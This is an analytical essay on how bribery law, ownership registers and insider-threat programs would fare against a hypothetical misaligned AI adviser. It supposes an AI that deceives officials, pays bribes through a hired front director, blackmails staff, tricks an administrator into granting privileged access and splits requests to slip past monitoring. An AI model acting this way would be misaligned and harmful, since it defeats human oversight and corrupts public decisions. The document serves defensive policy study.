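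The full judgment followed on 9 November. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the majority held that Diella is a program rather than a legal person, so the rules on a minister's eligibility and conflicting offices don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions. The majority's view makes legal sense, but it lets a system presented as a minister avoid the screening a human minister would face.

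The judges did set out some protections that don't depend on anyone's motive. Public bodies that use AI must keep it under human oversight and be able to suspend it if someone might have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The official who holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done through an AI system, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains. Investigators can therefore question that official, who may understand the system no better than the port official understood her adviser.

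Diella was still in use in November 2026, when it presented a procurement reform by video. In August the government had not yet fully explained how it would oversee tenders, so the case provides little evidence about whether an AI system would award contracts fairly. There is also no sign that Diella has pursued aims of its own. The opposition could at least go to court because the government had given the system a name, a face and a place in a decree, but it would have nothing to challenge if officials quietly consulted the same model.

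### Restoring independence

Checks and balances can still be useful when public bodies take advice from the same AI. Their members can argue with one another, and slow procedures give outsiders time to find problems. Public bodies can also use separate AI suppliers so that they don't all rely on the same advice.

Keeping one body fully independent may be more valuable than making all three slightly less dependent. Suppose two bodies always follow an adviser that recommends a bad measure. If the third decides for itself and misses half of such measures, the chance that one passes falls from 100% to 50%. If the third has the staff to work from original documents and misses only one in ten, the chance falls to 10%. An audit office or a court might suit this role, since it could concentrate on a limited number of cases.

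Deliberation helps when members know something the adviser didn't tell them. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A parliamentary committee could likewise hold its first discussion before it reads an AI briefing. Rivalry also helps, because an opposition member who wants to embarrass the government has a reason to call the dockers and ask what they think of the lease.

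An adviser shared by the president and legislators could try to exploit their rivalry by telling each side that the same bill strengthens its own branch. Open debate might well expose the contradiction, but would be less likely to if both sides read out speeches that the adviser had written.

Delay works best against false claims that events will soon disprove, such as an invented emergency that may be exposed within a week. It helps less against a slanted thirty-year forecast, which will look as plausible after a second reading as after the first.

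An AI system may also be able to wait and try again. If each attempt has a 12.5% chance of getting past three independent bodies, ten attempts would give it a 74% chance of getting at least one bad measure through. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a rejection doesn't make anyone more careful. But reviewers who judge each measure on its merits could reject nine versions without asking who keeps suggesting them.

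## Anti-corruption law and ownership registers

Corruption investigators ask who wants a proposal to pass, what that party paid, and whom it paid. Reviewers who judge a proposal only on its merits have no reason to ask who wants it to pass. Bribery law lets investigators punish officials who sell decisions, and ownership registers help them find the people behind the companies that pay the bribes. Legislators designed both the law and the registers with human buyers in mind.

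### The giver

*Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, section 201 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, is the main federal bribery statute. Its elements are fairly typical. It covers people who act for the federal government, so a city's port official would normally fall under state law or another federal statute. The United Nations Convention against Corruption is a treaty that lists offences member states must create, or at least consider creating, in their own law. In both texts, paying a bribe and taking one are separate offences.

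To convict someone of bribing a federal official, prosecutors must show that he corruptly gave, offered or promised something of value, intending to influence an official act. The offence applies to "whoever" does this. Congress's definition of that word covers individuals and companies but not software, so prosecutors couldn't charge the adviser in the port case.

Prosecutors might be able to charge the consultancy the AI used. Article 26 of the UN Convention against Corruption requires states to make companies liable for taking part in corruption, through criminal, civil or administrative penalties. But a fine has little effect on a company that consists of a website and an email address, and a criminal case against a company usually depends on what a human in it did and intended.

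The official's offence doesn't have this problem, because its wording doesn't mention a giver. Under section 201, an official is guilty if he corruptly accepts something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The matching offence in Article 15 of the Convention doesn't mention a giver either.

In 2023 Congress made it a crime for foreign officials to take certain bribes, but the money has to come from a "person" in US territory, a company with US-regulated securities, or another American person or business. If an AI system paid a foreign minister directly from its own cryptocurrency wallet, his lawyers could argue that no person had paid him. That argument would be much weaker if the money had passed through a company.

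### A bribe from sheiks who didn't exist

American courts have already dealt with bribes from an imaginary client. In the late 1970s, the FBI ran a sting called Abscam, in which undercover agents and a convicted fraudster claimed to represent two rich sheiks who might need to settle in the United States. *United States v. Carpentier*, a related appeal available on OpenJurist, describes both sheiks as fictitious. On 22 August 1979, Congressman Michael Myers went to a hotel near Kennedy Airport, explained that he could introduce private immigration bills, and left with $50,000 in $100 bills.

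Myers claimed at his trial that he had been "playacting" and had meant to keep the money without doing anything for it, but the jury didn't believe him. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Michael O. Myers* (1982) and added that playacting would have been no defence anyway. The test is the purpose for which the official knows he is getting the money. "Being influenced" refers to the intention he conveys to the payer, whatever he privately plans to do.

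On that reasoning, an official who takes the consultancy's money to mark down Bidder B is guilty if he knows what the money is for, even if the client he imagines doesn't exist. This is an inference, because human agents handed Myers the envelope and the court didn't have to consider a payment with no human behind it.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Cyrus T. Anderson* (1975) gives some further support. Anderson was a lobbyist for Spiegel, a mail-order company, and he paid Senator Daniel Brewster while Congress was considering higher postal rates. The jury convicted Anderson of bribery but found Brewster guilty only of accepting unlawful gratuities, a lesser offence. Anderson argued that the verdicts contradicted each other, but the court held that paying and receiving a bribe "are not interdependent offenses", because the two people may have different intentions. The court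 was upholding a giver's conviction, whereas in the AI case the principle would have to apply to a recipient, though it would be odd if the offences were independent in only one direction.

### What the official gets, does and intends

An AI system could offer a manager favors instead of money, such as writing his speeches or coaching his daughter for her exams, with almost no effort. An explicit trade of this kind would probably count as bribery under section 201, because "anything of value" is a broad phrase and the benefit can go to someone other than the official.

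The outcome is harder to predict if the adviser simply does better work for officials who tend to follow its advice. Their reports would improve and they might win promotions, without anyone having agreed to anything. Bribery requires an actual or intended exchange of one thing for another, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Particular Elements*, a guide for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors can prove the exchange from a pattern of payments and official acts, which is useful when the payer can't testify, but good service from an office tool doesn't look like a payment.

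The lesser gratuity offence covers a reward for an official act without a bargain beforehand, and carries up to two years in prison rather than the fifteen for bribery. It would help if an AI system paid the official only after the decision. The official would still have to understand what the money was for, so a stranger's deposit that he never noticed wouldn't make him guilty.

The official act raises few new difficulties, because the payer's identity doesn't affect whether awarding a lease is an official decision. An AI system might instead buy something smaller, such as a password or a confidential file. Section 201 also covers payment for an act that violates an official's duty, so selling a password could count. The employee who sold Bidder B's prices isn't a public official, but his conduct fits the private-sector bribery offence in Article 21, which the Convention asks states to consider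 creating.

A court can look for the recipient's own corrupt intent in the usual way. Article 28 of the Convention allows it to infer knowledge and intent from objective circumstances. If a manager receives $40,000 for market research he never did and excludes Bidder B three days later, the court needn't accept that he thought the money was a research fee.

The same kind of inference is riskier when prosecutors apply it to the giver, because it would lead them to Bidder A's innocent managers. Prosecutors may also be strongly tempted to find a human to charge, because the real payer can't stand trial.

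### The official who gains nothing

The port official who relied on the slanted risk assessment committed no bribery offence, because she took no money, received no favour and made no promise. Her signature was still far more useful to the AI system than the stolen prices.

*Anderson* helps explain why. The defendant's lawyers asked the trial judge to tell the jury that influencing a senator isn't corrupt in itself. The judge refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal because the wording could have suggested that influence accompanied by a gift was also innocent. But the court did not dispute that legislators should consider responsible views on pending bills, and it wrote that "influence devoid of unlawful means is innocuous."

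This is a sensible rule. If an official could go to prison because somebody with hidden aims had persuaded her, she would have good reason to avoid meeting lobbyists or reading letters from residents. Investigators would also have to determine whether she followed bad advice honestly or for some other reason, and they usually do that by looking for what she gained.

The Convention's nearest alternative is abuse of functions, in Article 19. An official can commit it without gaining anything herself, because the undue advantage may go to another person or entity. But she must break the law in carrying out her duties, and do so to obtain that advantage. The port official did neither. The Convention also only requires states to consider making abuse of functions an offence.

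Bribery law doesn't fit an official coerced by a threat to expose an affair, because the threat is not a thing of value. Extortion law would treat him as a victim, which gives him a reason to go to the police, unless the AI system is instead threatening to expose evidence of an earlier crime.

Bribery law therefore gives an AI system a reason to deceive or persuade officials rather than pay them. A human briber has the same incentive, but usually needs an official to favour someone in particular and has to explain why. An AI adviser that already writes the official's briefings can persuade the official as part of its ordinary work.

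### Wealth without an explanation

Some laws let investigators act without proving a bargain. Article 20 of the Convention requires each state to consider making illicit enrichment a crime, subject to its constitution and basic legal principles. Illicit enrichment is a significant increase in a public official's assets that he can't reasonably explain by his lawful income. Prosecutors need not identify the giver, the favour or the official act. Many lawyers object that this comes close to making the accused prove his innocence.

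Britain's unexplained wealth orders, which came into use in 2018, are a civil version. A court can order someone to explain how he obtained property worth more than £50,000 if his known lawful income looks too small to have paid for it. The orders apply only to people who hold a prominent public role abroad or have suspected links to serious crime. If the person doesn't answer, the authorities can ask a court to take the property, and the court will presume it came from unlawful conduct unless he shows otherwise.

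The first stage of either procedure works the same way when the principal is an AI. Somebody still asks the manager how he bought a new boat on a public salary. But both procedures depend on a person getting visibly richer, so they would miss the port official, the residents and anyone the AI system paid in small amounts.

Suppose an AI system has £1 million to spend. If it gave ten officials £100,000 each, they might have trouble explaining the money. If it gave 500 people £2,000 each, none of them would receive enough to attract an unexplained wealth order. But many more people could then report something odd, as with a coup plot split into hundreds of small tasks.

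### Who the register would name

Investigators who find the payment will then want to know who is behind the company that sent it. A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company, which is a legal person. Ownership registers exist because companies can own other companies in a chain, and the police need to know who is at the end of it.

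The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the main international standards against money laundering, uses this definition and has a procedure for difficult cases. A bank should first look for a human with a controlling share of the company. If it finds none, or doubts that the shareholder is really in charge, it should look for a human who controls the company in another way. If that also fails, it should identify the senior manager.

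The fallback is reasonable for a company with thousands of small shareholders, but it works badly when an AI system controls the company. Suppose the port consultancy's director answered an online advertisement and lets the consultancy use his passport for $300 a month. The form would list him as manager, and perhaps also as owner, and it would be complete. A clerk would have no reason to look further, because the procedure always produces a person's name.

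The director's name is still useful because the police can visit him, and he can show them the advertisement and his emails. They would then know he was a front, but they would probably assume another human had hired him.

The European Union's new rules could make such a case easier to spot. Its anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from 10 July 2027, sets the usual ownership threshold at 25%. If a company can't identify a beneficial owner, it must say so and explain why, and it must list its senior managers separately instead of presenting them as the owners. An investigator could then search for companies with no known owner. This would help only if the company filled in the form honestly. An AI system that had already hired a director could have him declare that he owned all the shares.

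The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required millions of companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. In March 2025, FinCEN gave American companies an interim exemption. On 11 August 2026, it announced a final rule making the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information that US persons had already filed.

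American companies need not report their owners, even if foreigners ultimately own them, as Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) points out. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but only their non-American owners. So if the consultancy were an American company, it would have no federal register entry for the police to check. Banks check their customers themselves, and the police could ask the consultancy's bank for its file, but they would first have to know which bank it used.

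The new rule narrows the reporting duty but does not repeal the Act, and National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes that a later administration could restore the duty. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review a decision upholding the Act. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the new rule, arguing that it exempts 99.9% of the entities the Act was meant to cover, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). A victory would restore a useful source of leads. But the original rule also counted senior officers as people in control, so naming the hired director would have satisfied it.

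### A company with no members

All these procedures depend on there being a human to name. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may allow a company with no such human. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common and flexible type of business whose owners are called members.

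In Bayern's method, a person sets up an LLC with himself as the only member. He adopts an operating agreement, the private document that governs how the company runs. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software decides. He then withdraws, leaving the software to make decisions for a company that can own property and sign contracts.

An LLC normally has to dissolve if it goes without members for a set period, which is 90 days under a model law that many states have used. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who replied to him in 2019, thought courts were unlikely to read the statutes this way, since legislators never intended to create companies that nobody owned. A judge might also question how an agreement among members could still govern a company that had none. Scherer's reading seems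 more likely to win in court, but the company could go on paying invoices until somebody challenged it there.

Idaho denied AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws don't really answer Bayern's argument, in which the company is the legal person and the software only determines what the company does. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 comes closer, because it would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers.

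The memberless company is probably more of a legal puzzle than a practical method for an AI system trying to stay hidden. A bank that asked who controlled the company would get a strange or false answer. Hiring a director is cheaper, and he would give the bank the ordinary answer it expects.

Definitions of a person also limit two American laws against hidden backers. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do certain political work for a "foreign principal" to register. The term covers foreign governments and parties, people outside the United States, and organisations formed or based abroad, but not an AI system acting for itself, wherever its servers are. Straw-donor law forbids a person to make a federal campaign contribution in another person's name, or to knowingly let someone else use their name for one. "Person" here means an individual or some kind of organisation.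 The law would apply if the consultancy paid fifty people to donate to a candidate for Congress, because the consultancy is an organisation. If the AI system paid them directly from a wallet, the donors could argue that no other person had made the contributions, though a court might well reject that argument. The use of another person's name matters because the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Brewster* treats genuine contributions to a real political committee as lawful.

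### One payment from wallet to official

Suppose the port authority also has a procurement manager who decides which bidders reach the final round. The adviser, posing as the consultancy, offers him $40,000 to exclude Bidder B, and he agrees. The money comes from a cryptocurrency wallet that the AI system controls and passes through a design firm his wife owns.

| Step | What could flag it | Whom the records point to |
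|---|---|---|
| Wallet to the consultancy's account at a cryptocurrency exchange | Identity checks on a new customer; questions about who controls the wallet | The hired director |
| Exchange to the consultancy's bank | Sender details on the transfer; a company with no staff or trading history | The hired director |
| Bank to the design firm | A large payment between companies that have never dealt with each other | The manager's wife |
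| Design firm to the couple's joint account | Asset declarations; a tax or illicit-enrichment inquiry | The manager |
| Manager excludes Bidder B | An audit of the tender, or a complaint from Bidder B | The manager, and Bidder A as the apparent beneficiary |

The controls at the exchange and the banks mostly don't depend on motive. Article 14 of the Convention requires states to have rules for identifying customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions. States must also consider requiring banks to keep accurate sender details with each electronic transfer and to check transfers that lack them more closely. A compliance officer can question a payment from a company with no staff without any theory of who is behind it.

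The AI system's payments are easier to trace than those made to Myers. The people who paid him could hand over an envelope, and Raymond Lederer, another congressman in the Abscam case, got his $50,000 in a brown paper bag. An AI system has to move money electronically, which leaves records, or hire a courier, who might mention the unusual job to someone. But banks process a great many ordinary invoices, and $40,000 for design work may not stand out unless someone already suspects the manager.

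If the police do arrest him, they will offer him a lighter sentence if he names whoever paid him. This often works when the briber is human. The case against Anderson relied heavily on two insiders who testified under immunity: the senator's former aide, and a close friend of Anderson's who had cashed cheques for him. Both had dealt with Anderson in person and could describe what he wanted.

The manager can only name the consultancy. Its director can describe the advertisement, the monthly fee and some polite emails. Neither is hiding anything, but a prosecutor may find that hard to believe. The police might spend months looking for a human fixer while Bidder A's managers hire lawyers.

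They could still do some damage to the campaign without finding out who ran it. Article 31 of the Convention requires states, as far as their legal systems allow, to make it possible to freeze and confiscate property used in corruption offences. That could cover the consultancy's bank account and whatever it held at the exchange, though not necessarily a wallet whose keys only the AI system had. The adviser would still be working for the port authority, which might ask it to check the manager's old tenders for anything suspicious.

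## Insider-threat programs

The procurement manager's employer could have noticed him before the police did. It knew which files he opened, what he had declared about his finances and whether he had fallen out with his boss. An insider-threat program combines this kind of information so that an organisation can spot staff who may misuse their access. US federal agencies run some of the best-documented programs for people who handle classified information.

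### How the American programs work

President Barack Obama ordered the programs in Executive Order 13587, signed on 7 October 2011. The year before, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had given WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified documents. The order applies to every federal agency that operates or uses a classified computer network. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains the order and the minimum standards for carrying it out.

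An agency must appoint a senior official and set up a team that can see records from its counter-intelligence, security, computing and personnel offices. These include reports of foreign contacts and travel, financial disclosures, polygraph results and disciplinary files. The team must also be able to monitor what people do on classified networks. Staff take a course on the signs of an insider threat and the methods adversaries use to recruit people. They take it within 30 days of getting access and every year afterwards.

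The task force's later *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists computer events worth logging, such as downloads to portable devices, after-hours use of privileged accounts and attempts to turn off logging. It also lists useful personnel records, including performance reviews, compulsory deductions from pay and complaints about lateness. Staff with security clearances also undergo continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment. Previously, investigators reviewed clearance holders only every five or ten years.

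The policy covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it applies to an employee whom an AI system has deceived. But its definition of an employee excludes the President and Vice President, who would matter a great deal in a campaign for power.

### Motives and the critical path

Investigators often learn four motives for spying under the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Ideology includes loyalty to another country. Coercion usually means blackmail. Ego covers the wish to feel important, and often the wish to get even with an employer for a lack of recognition.

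A motive alone is weak evidence of a threat, since many people have debts or a high opinion of themselves. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers model how the risk builds over time. It starts with a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules. Stressors then add to it, and the person starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues. The organisation often responds badly, and a hostile act may follow.

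For example, an engineer who has always resented authority loses a promotion in the middle of a divorce. He argues with his team and starts working alone at night. His manager finds him tiresome and moves him to another department without asking what is wrong. Three months later he copies the department's designs for a competitor. A better manager might have prevented this by talking to him, which is why the model is popular with people who run these programs. The model helps organise a case but does not reliably predict betrayal, and some psychologists argue that ordinary workplace relationships can lead people to betrayal in several different ways.

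### What moved American spies and what exposed them

The main public evidence on motives comes from a series of studies by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. One of them, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), examines 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. It traces the center's origin to John Walker, who betrayed the US Navy's codes for 20 years and was one of 11 Americans arrested for espionage in 1985.

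An earlier report in the series, Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), covers 173 people from 1947 to 2007. Of those who began spying after 1990, 80% received no payment, and about two-thirds volunteered rather than being recruited. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive, though 65% of American spies were still native born, as Secrecy News noted. So a search for sudden wealth would already have missed most recent human spies.

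Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she disagreed with American policy. She took no money except for some expenses, and she memorised documents instead of carrying them out of the building. A colleague reported a gut feeling about her in 1996, but she admitted nothing when a security officer interviewed her. The officer took up the case again four years later, after hearing that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and the FBI arrested her in 2001. The Navy spy John Walker was also reported by someone he knew, his former wife.

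Other colleagues have noticed something and kept quiet. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, some said after an arrest that they hadn't thought the conduct important enough to report, hadn't known how to report it, or hadn't wanted to be a "snitch."

All these people were caught, which limits what we can learn from their cases. If investigators mostly look for foreign contacts and money, they will mostly find spies who have them. The share of spies with neither could be higher among those who remain undiscovered, but nobody knows by how much.

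More recent research, cited in Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. But it covers a much wider range of incidents, including careless mistakes as well as deliberate harm, so the average is a poor guide to how long it would take to stop a patient spy.

### An employee whose handler is the office assistant

Suppose a defence agency gives its staff an AI assistant, and the assistant is trying to gain control of the system that schedules military transport. It doesn't have permission to change the system, so it tells a systems administrator that a software migration will fail unless she creates a service account (an account used by a program rather than a person) with full rights over the schedule. It fills in the technical justification. She is busy and the justification looks sensible, so she creates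 the account.

The insider-threat team would find very little in the file of an employee directed by an AI. She hasn't met any foreigners or taken any unusual trips. A human handler might be a diplomat she met at a conference, but her handler is a program that the agency installed on her computer. She has no reason to report talking to it, because everyone in the office talks to it.

There is no money either. If the assistant has been helping her for months, her performance reviews may have improved, and under the 2024 guide such personnel information can offset other warning signs. She has no grievance or divided loyalty, and she thinks she is preventing an outage. The assistant may have praised her work, but an investigator who read the messages would see the ordinary politeness of office software. She does something harmful on an otherwise normal morning, without having moved along the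 critical path at all.

The program should do better against other kinds of proxy. Suppose the assistant has read a colleague's email and threatens, under a false name, to expose his affair. He may start to avoid people, miss deadlines or make strange requests, and someone may ask him what is wrong. A paid proxy with debts would also look much like an ordinary insider. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) describes an official American warning that foreign intelligence services now recruit through ordinary hiring and professional outreach. If the assistant posed as a recruitment firm, an employee who remembered that warning might report it, though investigators would then presumably look for a foreign service.

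American law also focuses on foreign powers. It requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately if there are signs that someone has disclosed classified information to a foreign power or its agent. A misaligned AI system acting for itself is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. In practice an agency would probably refer a serious leak anyway, since it wouldn't know who was behind it, but the FBI would start with the wrong suspects.

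### Why a missing motive makes alerts harder to use

A program can't investigate everyone with unusual computer activity, so it combines warning signs. Suppose 100,000 people have access to a network, and 10 of them work for a human handler. An alert for unusual activity flags half of the insiders and 1% of everyone else. The team then looks for a personal sign, such as unexplained money, an unreported foreign contact or a serious grievance. Suppose 60% of the insiders and 5% of other staff have one.

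If an AI system has deceived ten ordinary employees instead, they are no more likely than their colleagues to show a personal sign. The figures are all invented, and the calculation assumes that the two kinds of sign are independent.

| Group | Number | Unusual activity | Unusual activity and a personal sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent staff | 99,990 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Insiders with a human handler | 10 | 5 | 3 |
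| Employees deceived by an AI, in place of those insiders | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |

With human handlers, about one in 18 of the people left at the end is an insider, so the list is worth investigating. With the AI, it is about one in 200. The alert worked equally well in both cases, but with the AI, the second check removed 95% of the insiders.

For its second check, the team could instead ask whether any human had independently requested the change and whether the new account needed those rights. If 80% of the deceived employees and 5% of innocent staff failed this check, the list would contain 4 deceived employees and 50 others. That is about as good as the search for human spies, and it doesn't require judging anyone's character.

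A worse problem arises if the team itself uses AI to read its files. These files record who has debts, who is unhappy and who has something to hide, so a misaligned system could use them to choose whom to approach. The 2024 guide encourages programs to automate their access to records, for good reasons. But an agency that gave the same AI system the job of watching its staff would repeat Iraq's mistake of relying on a single security agency, Nazim Kzar's.

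### Controls that depend on the act

The administrator's new account would still leave a record, because agencies log changes to accounts and increases in access rights, whatever the reason for them. They also log large downloads and a person's first connection to a system.

An AI system could avoid some of these alerts by asking 300 people for one document each. Monitoring that compares each employee with their own past behaviour would miss this. A security team might find the pattern by grouping the requests by the AI system that prompted them, but only if the logs recorded that system's role.

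Separation of duties is probably a stronger protection. It divides a sensitive process between people, so that the administrator who creates an account can't also approve it. Like a two-person rule, it works even if the administrator is loyal. An approver who knew the transport system could ask why a migration tool needed to change the schedule, provided he read the request himself rather than the assistant's summary.

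Colleagues can help in the same way. A colleague may hear that the administrator created a powerful account because the assistant told her to, and think this is a poor reason. He doesn't have to suspect her of anything, which should make it easier to speak up than it was for people who suspected a spy. But if everybody follows the assistant's advice, he may not question her reason.

He also needs a safe way to report it. The minimum standards require a secure electronic channel, and the 2024 guide doesn't count a channel as secure if people outside the insider-threat program can see the reports. The guide allows a channel as simple as a link that opens an email, but that link shouldn't count as secure if the office assistant can read outgoing mail.

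### Guidance on AI agents

Security agencies and companies have begun to update their advice, but most of it treats AI as a tool or as the insider, and very little covers an AI that recruits insiders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its general guide for organisations in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Security Today, the guide's AI section warns about staff who tamper with AI models or put sensitive data into unapproved ones, and about outside attackers who deceive staff with AI-written messages or deepfakes.

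The second warning is useful here because employees who learn to check strange voice messages will sometimes catch an AI system that sends them. But the attacker in the guide is an outsider. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide doesn't cover the risk from an organisation's own AI agents. Several security executives interviewed for the article thought this was a serious gap, though some sell products that would fill it.

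Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) treat the AI model as an insider in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They argue that a model with access to classified data can leak, sabotage or steal much as a person can, but most existing rules define an insider as a person. They want the government to test models under realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and limit the damage a model could do if testing and monitoring failed. They caution that bad behaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will behave that way in use.

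The memo mentions facts relevant to the recruitment problem but doesn't discuss the problem itself. It lists cleared personnel among the resources that AI models can now reach, and reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has over 1.3 million users. It also lists blackmail among the behaviours researchers have seen in experiments, but classifies it as a possible leak of information. In an AI-directed campaign, what the blackmailed person does next might be more dangerous than the leak.

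Darktrace, a security company, describes a closer case in a blog post, in which AI validates and encourages an employee who is already thinking of harming his employer. It proposes monitoring the prompts staff type, which could reveal such an employee's intentions. But the administrator's prompts would be innocent, so the team would have to read the assistant's replies.

Many organisations couldn't do that yet. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a US defence bulletin in which 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing. In October 2026 three federal agencies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery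 and reporting. David Soto, the security chief at the company Trellix, was still calling the government's efforts on agents "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

These programs wouldn't need a new theory of insider risk to cover AI systems that recruit employees. The annual course already covers how adversaries recruit people, so it could include a scenario in which an approved AI assistant asks for a favour. Testers could check whether a model tries to get employees to do things it isn't allowed to do itself. Choosing what should trigger an alert would be hard, because a well-behaved assistant also makes such requests when it follows the rules for human approval.

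## Sabotage and rallies run through recruits who did not know their employer

An AI system that needed something done outside the office would have to recruit strangers. The closest human precedent comes from Russian organisations, which have shown that this can work from another continent. In 2016 a company in St Petersburg got Americans to hold political rallies. Since 2022 Russian intelligence services have used the messaging app Telegram to hire people to set fires and plant bombs in Europe. The recruits received their instructions online, and many were wrong about who employed them or never asked.

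### How the rallies worked

The company was the Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran fake American accounts on social media. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with contacts in the Russian military, funded it. By July 2016 more than eighty employees were working on the American operation, according to the 2018 indictment of the agency, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces.

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. election, described the agency's method. An employee announced a rally from an account that already had an American following, such as the Facebook group Being Patriotic. The employee then messaged many followers and asked one who sounded keen to coordinate the event. The employee usually said they couldn't attend because they had a prior commitment or were in another part of the country. The agency referred reporters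 who wanted to know more to the coordinator, so a real American answered their questions.

Mueller's team identified dozens of these rallies, the earliest a "confederate rally" planned for Houston in November 2015. Attendance ranged from almost nobody to hundreds of people. The agency paid one Florida woman over $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform, and paid someone else to build a cage on a flatbed truck. From March 2016, its budget included payments to "activists". One of its spreadsheets listed the tasks and contact details of more than 100 Americans it had recruited through Instagram.

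Prosecutors at the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the recruits didn't know they were dealing with Russians, and Mueller found no evidence that any American had knowingly coordinated with the agency. Many of the coordinators were presumably persuaded proxies who already held the views on the placards. The agency didn't need those views to agree, and on 12 November 2016 it organised one rally in New York to support the president-elect and another to reject him. Anyone who tried to identify the organiser by asking who gained from each rally would probably have looked for two organisers.

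### What exposed the agency

Journalists began reporting on the agency's American operations between June 2014 and June 2015, before the first known rally. The agency deleted some email accounts and continued its operations. On 6 September 2017, almost 22 months after the date of the Houston rally, Facebook disclosed that Russians had bought political advertisements on its platform. A week later an employee, Irina Kaverzina, wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she had been busy covering tracks.

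The press also uncovered the rallies, and The Daily Beast's *Russian Trolls Had More Boots on the Ground Than We Knew* claims that its own newsroom reported them first. DFRLab's *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019) pointed out that much of Mueller's account confirmed what researchers and reporters had already found. In these accounts, outsiders rather than the recruits raised the alarm.

Investigators then had several ways to connect the accounts to Prigozhin. His company Concord had paid the agency through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of affiliates and labelled the payments as software support. Agency staff had opened PayPal accounts with stolen American identities and used rented servers in the United States to hide their location. Mueller's team also obtained internal emails, budgets, performance reviews and a manual, though the Justice Department blacked out many of the sources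 in the public version of his report.

There was a clue to the funder's identity in May 2016, when an employee persuaded an American to hold a sign in front of the White House wishing "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. The employee explained that the boss was "our funder". Prigozhin turned 55 three days later.

In February 2018, about 21 months after the Houston rally, a grand jury indicted Prigozhin, twelve other Russians and three companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that none of the defendants was in custody and that Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Prigozhin died in 2023 without standing trial.

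### Saboteurs hired over Telegram

European governments expelled more than 600 Russian intelligence officers with diplomatic posts between 2022 and 2025. UA.News' *Attacks on Starlink and the Involvement of Criminal Elements* reports that the Russian services then turned to handlers in Russia or Belarus, who recruit through messaging apps and pay in cryptocurrency. The expulsions therefore seem to have made the people directing the recruits harder to reach.

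The most useful public count comes from two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, which by February 2026 had recorded 151 Russian operations in Europe since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They include only cases they can confidently attribute to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). They also recorded 172 perpetrators, 95% of whom were not professional agents, according to Sofokleous10's *Ρωσία* (2026). Not all of them are in custody. Two Ukrainians whom Poland blames for attacks on a railway line in November 2025 fled to Belarus. In one of the larger cases, prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over parcels that caught fire at DHL warehouses in 2024.

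The same researchers had earlier counted 110 operations up to July 2025. Dnevnik.hr's *Rusija ima plan za destabilizaciju Europe* reports that the authorities had foiled 21 of them. The authorities probably foiled more, because security services don't publish everything they stop. Of the 41 operations added by February 2026, the researchers identified 29 only in retrospect, often because the police had to finish investigating first.

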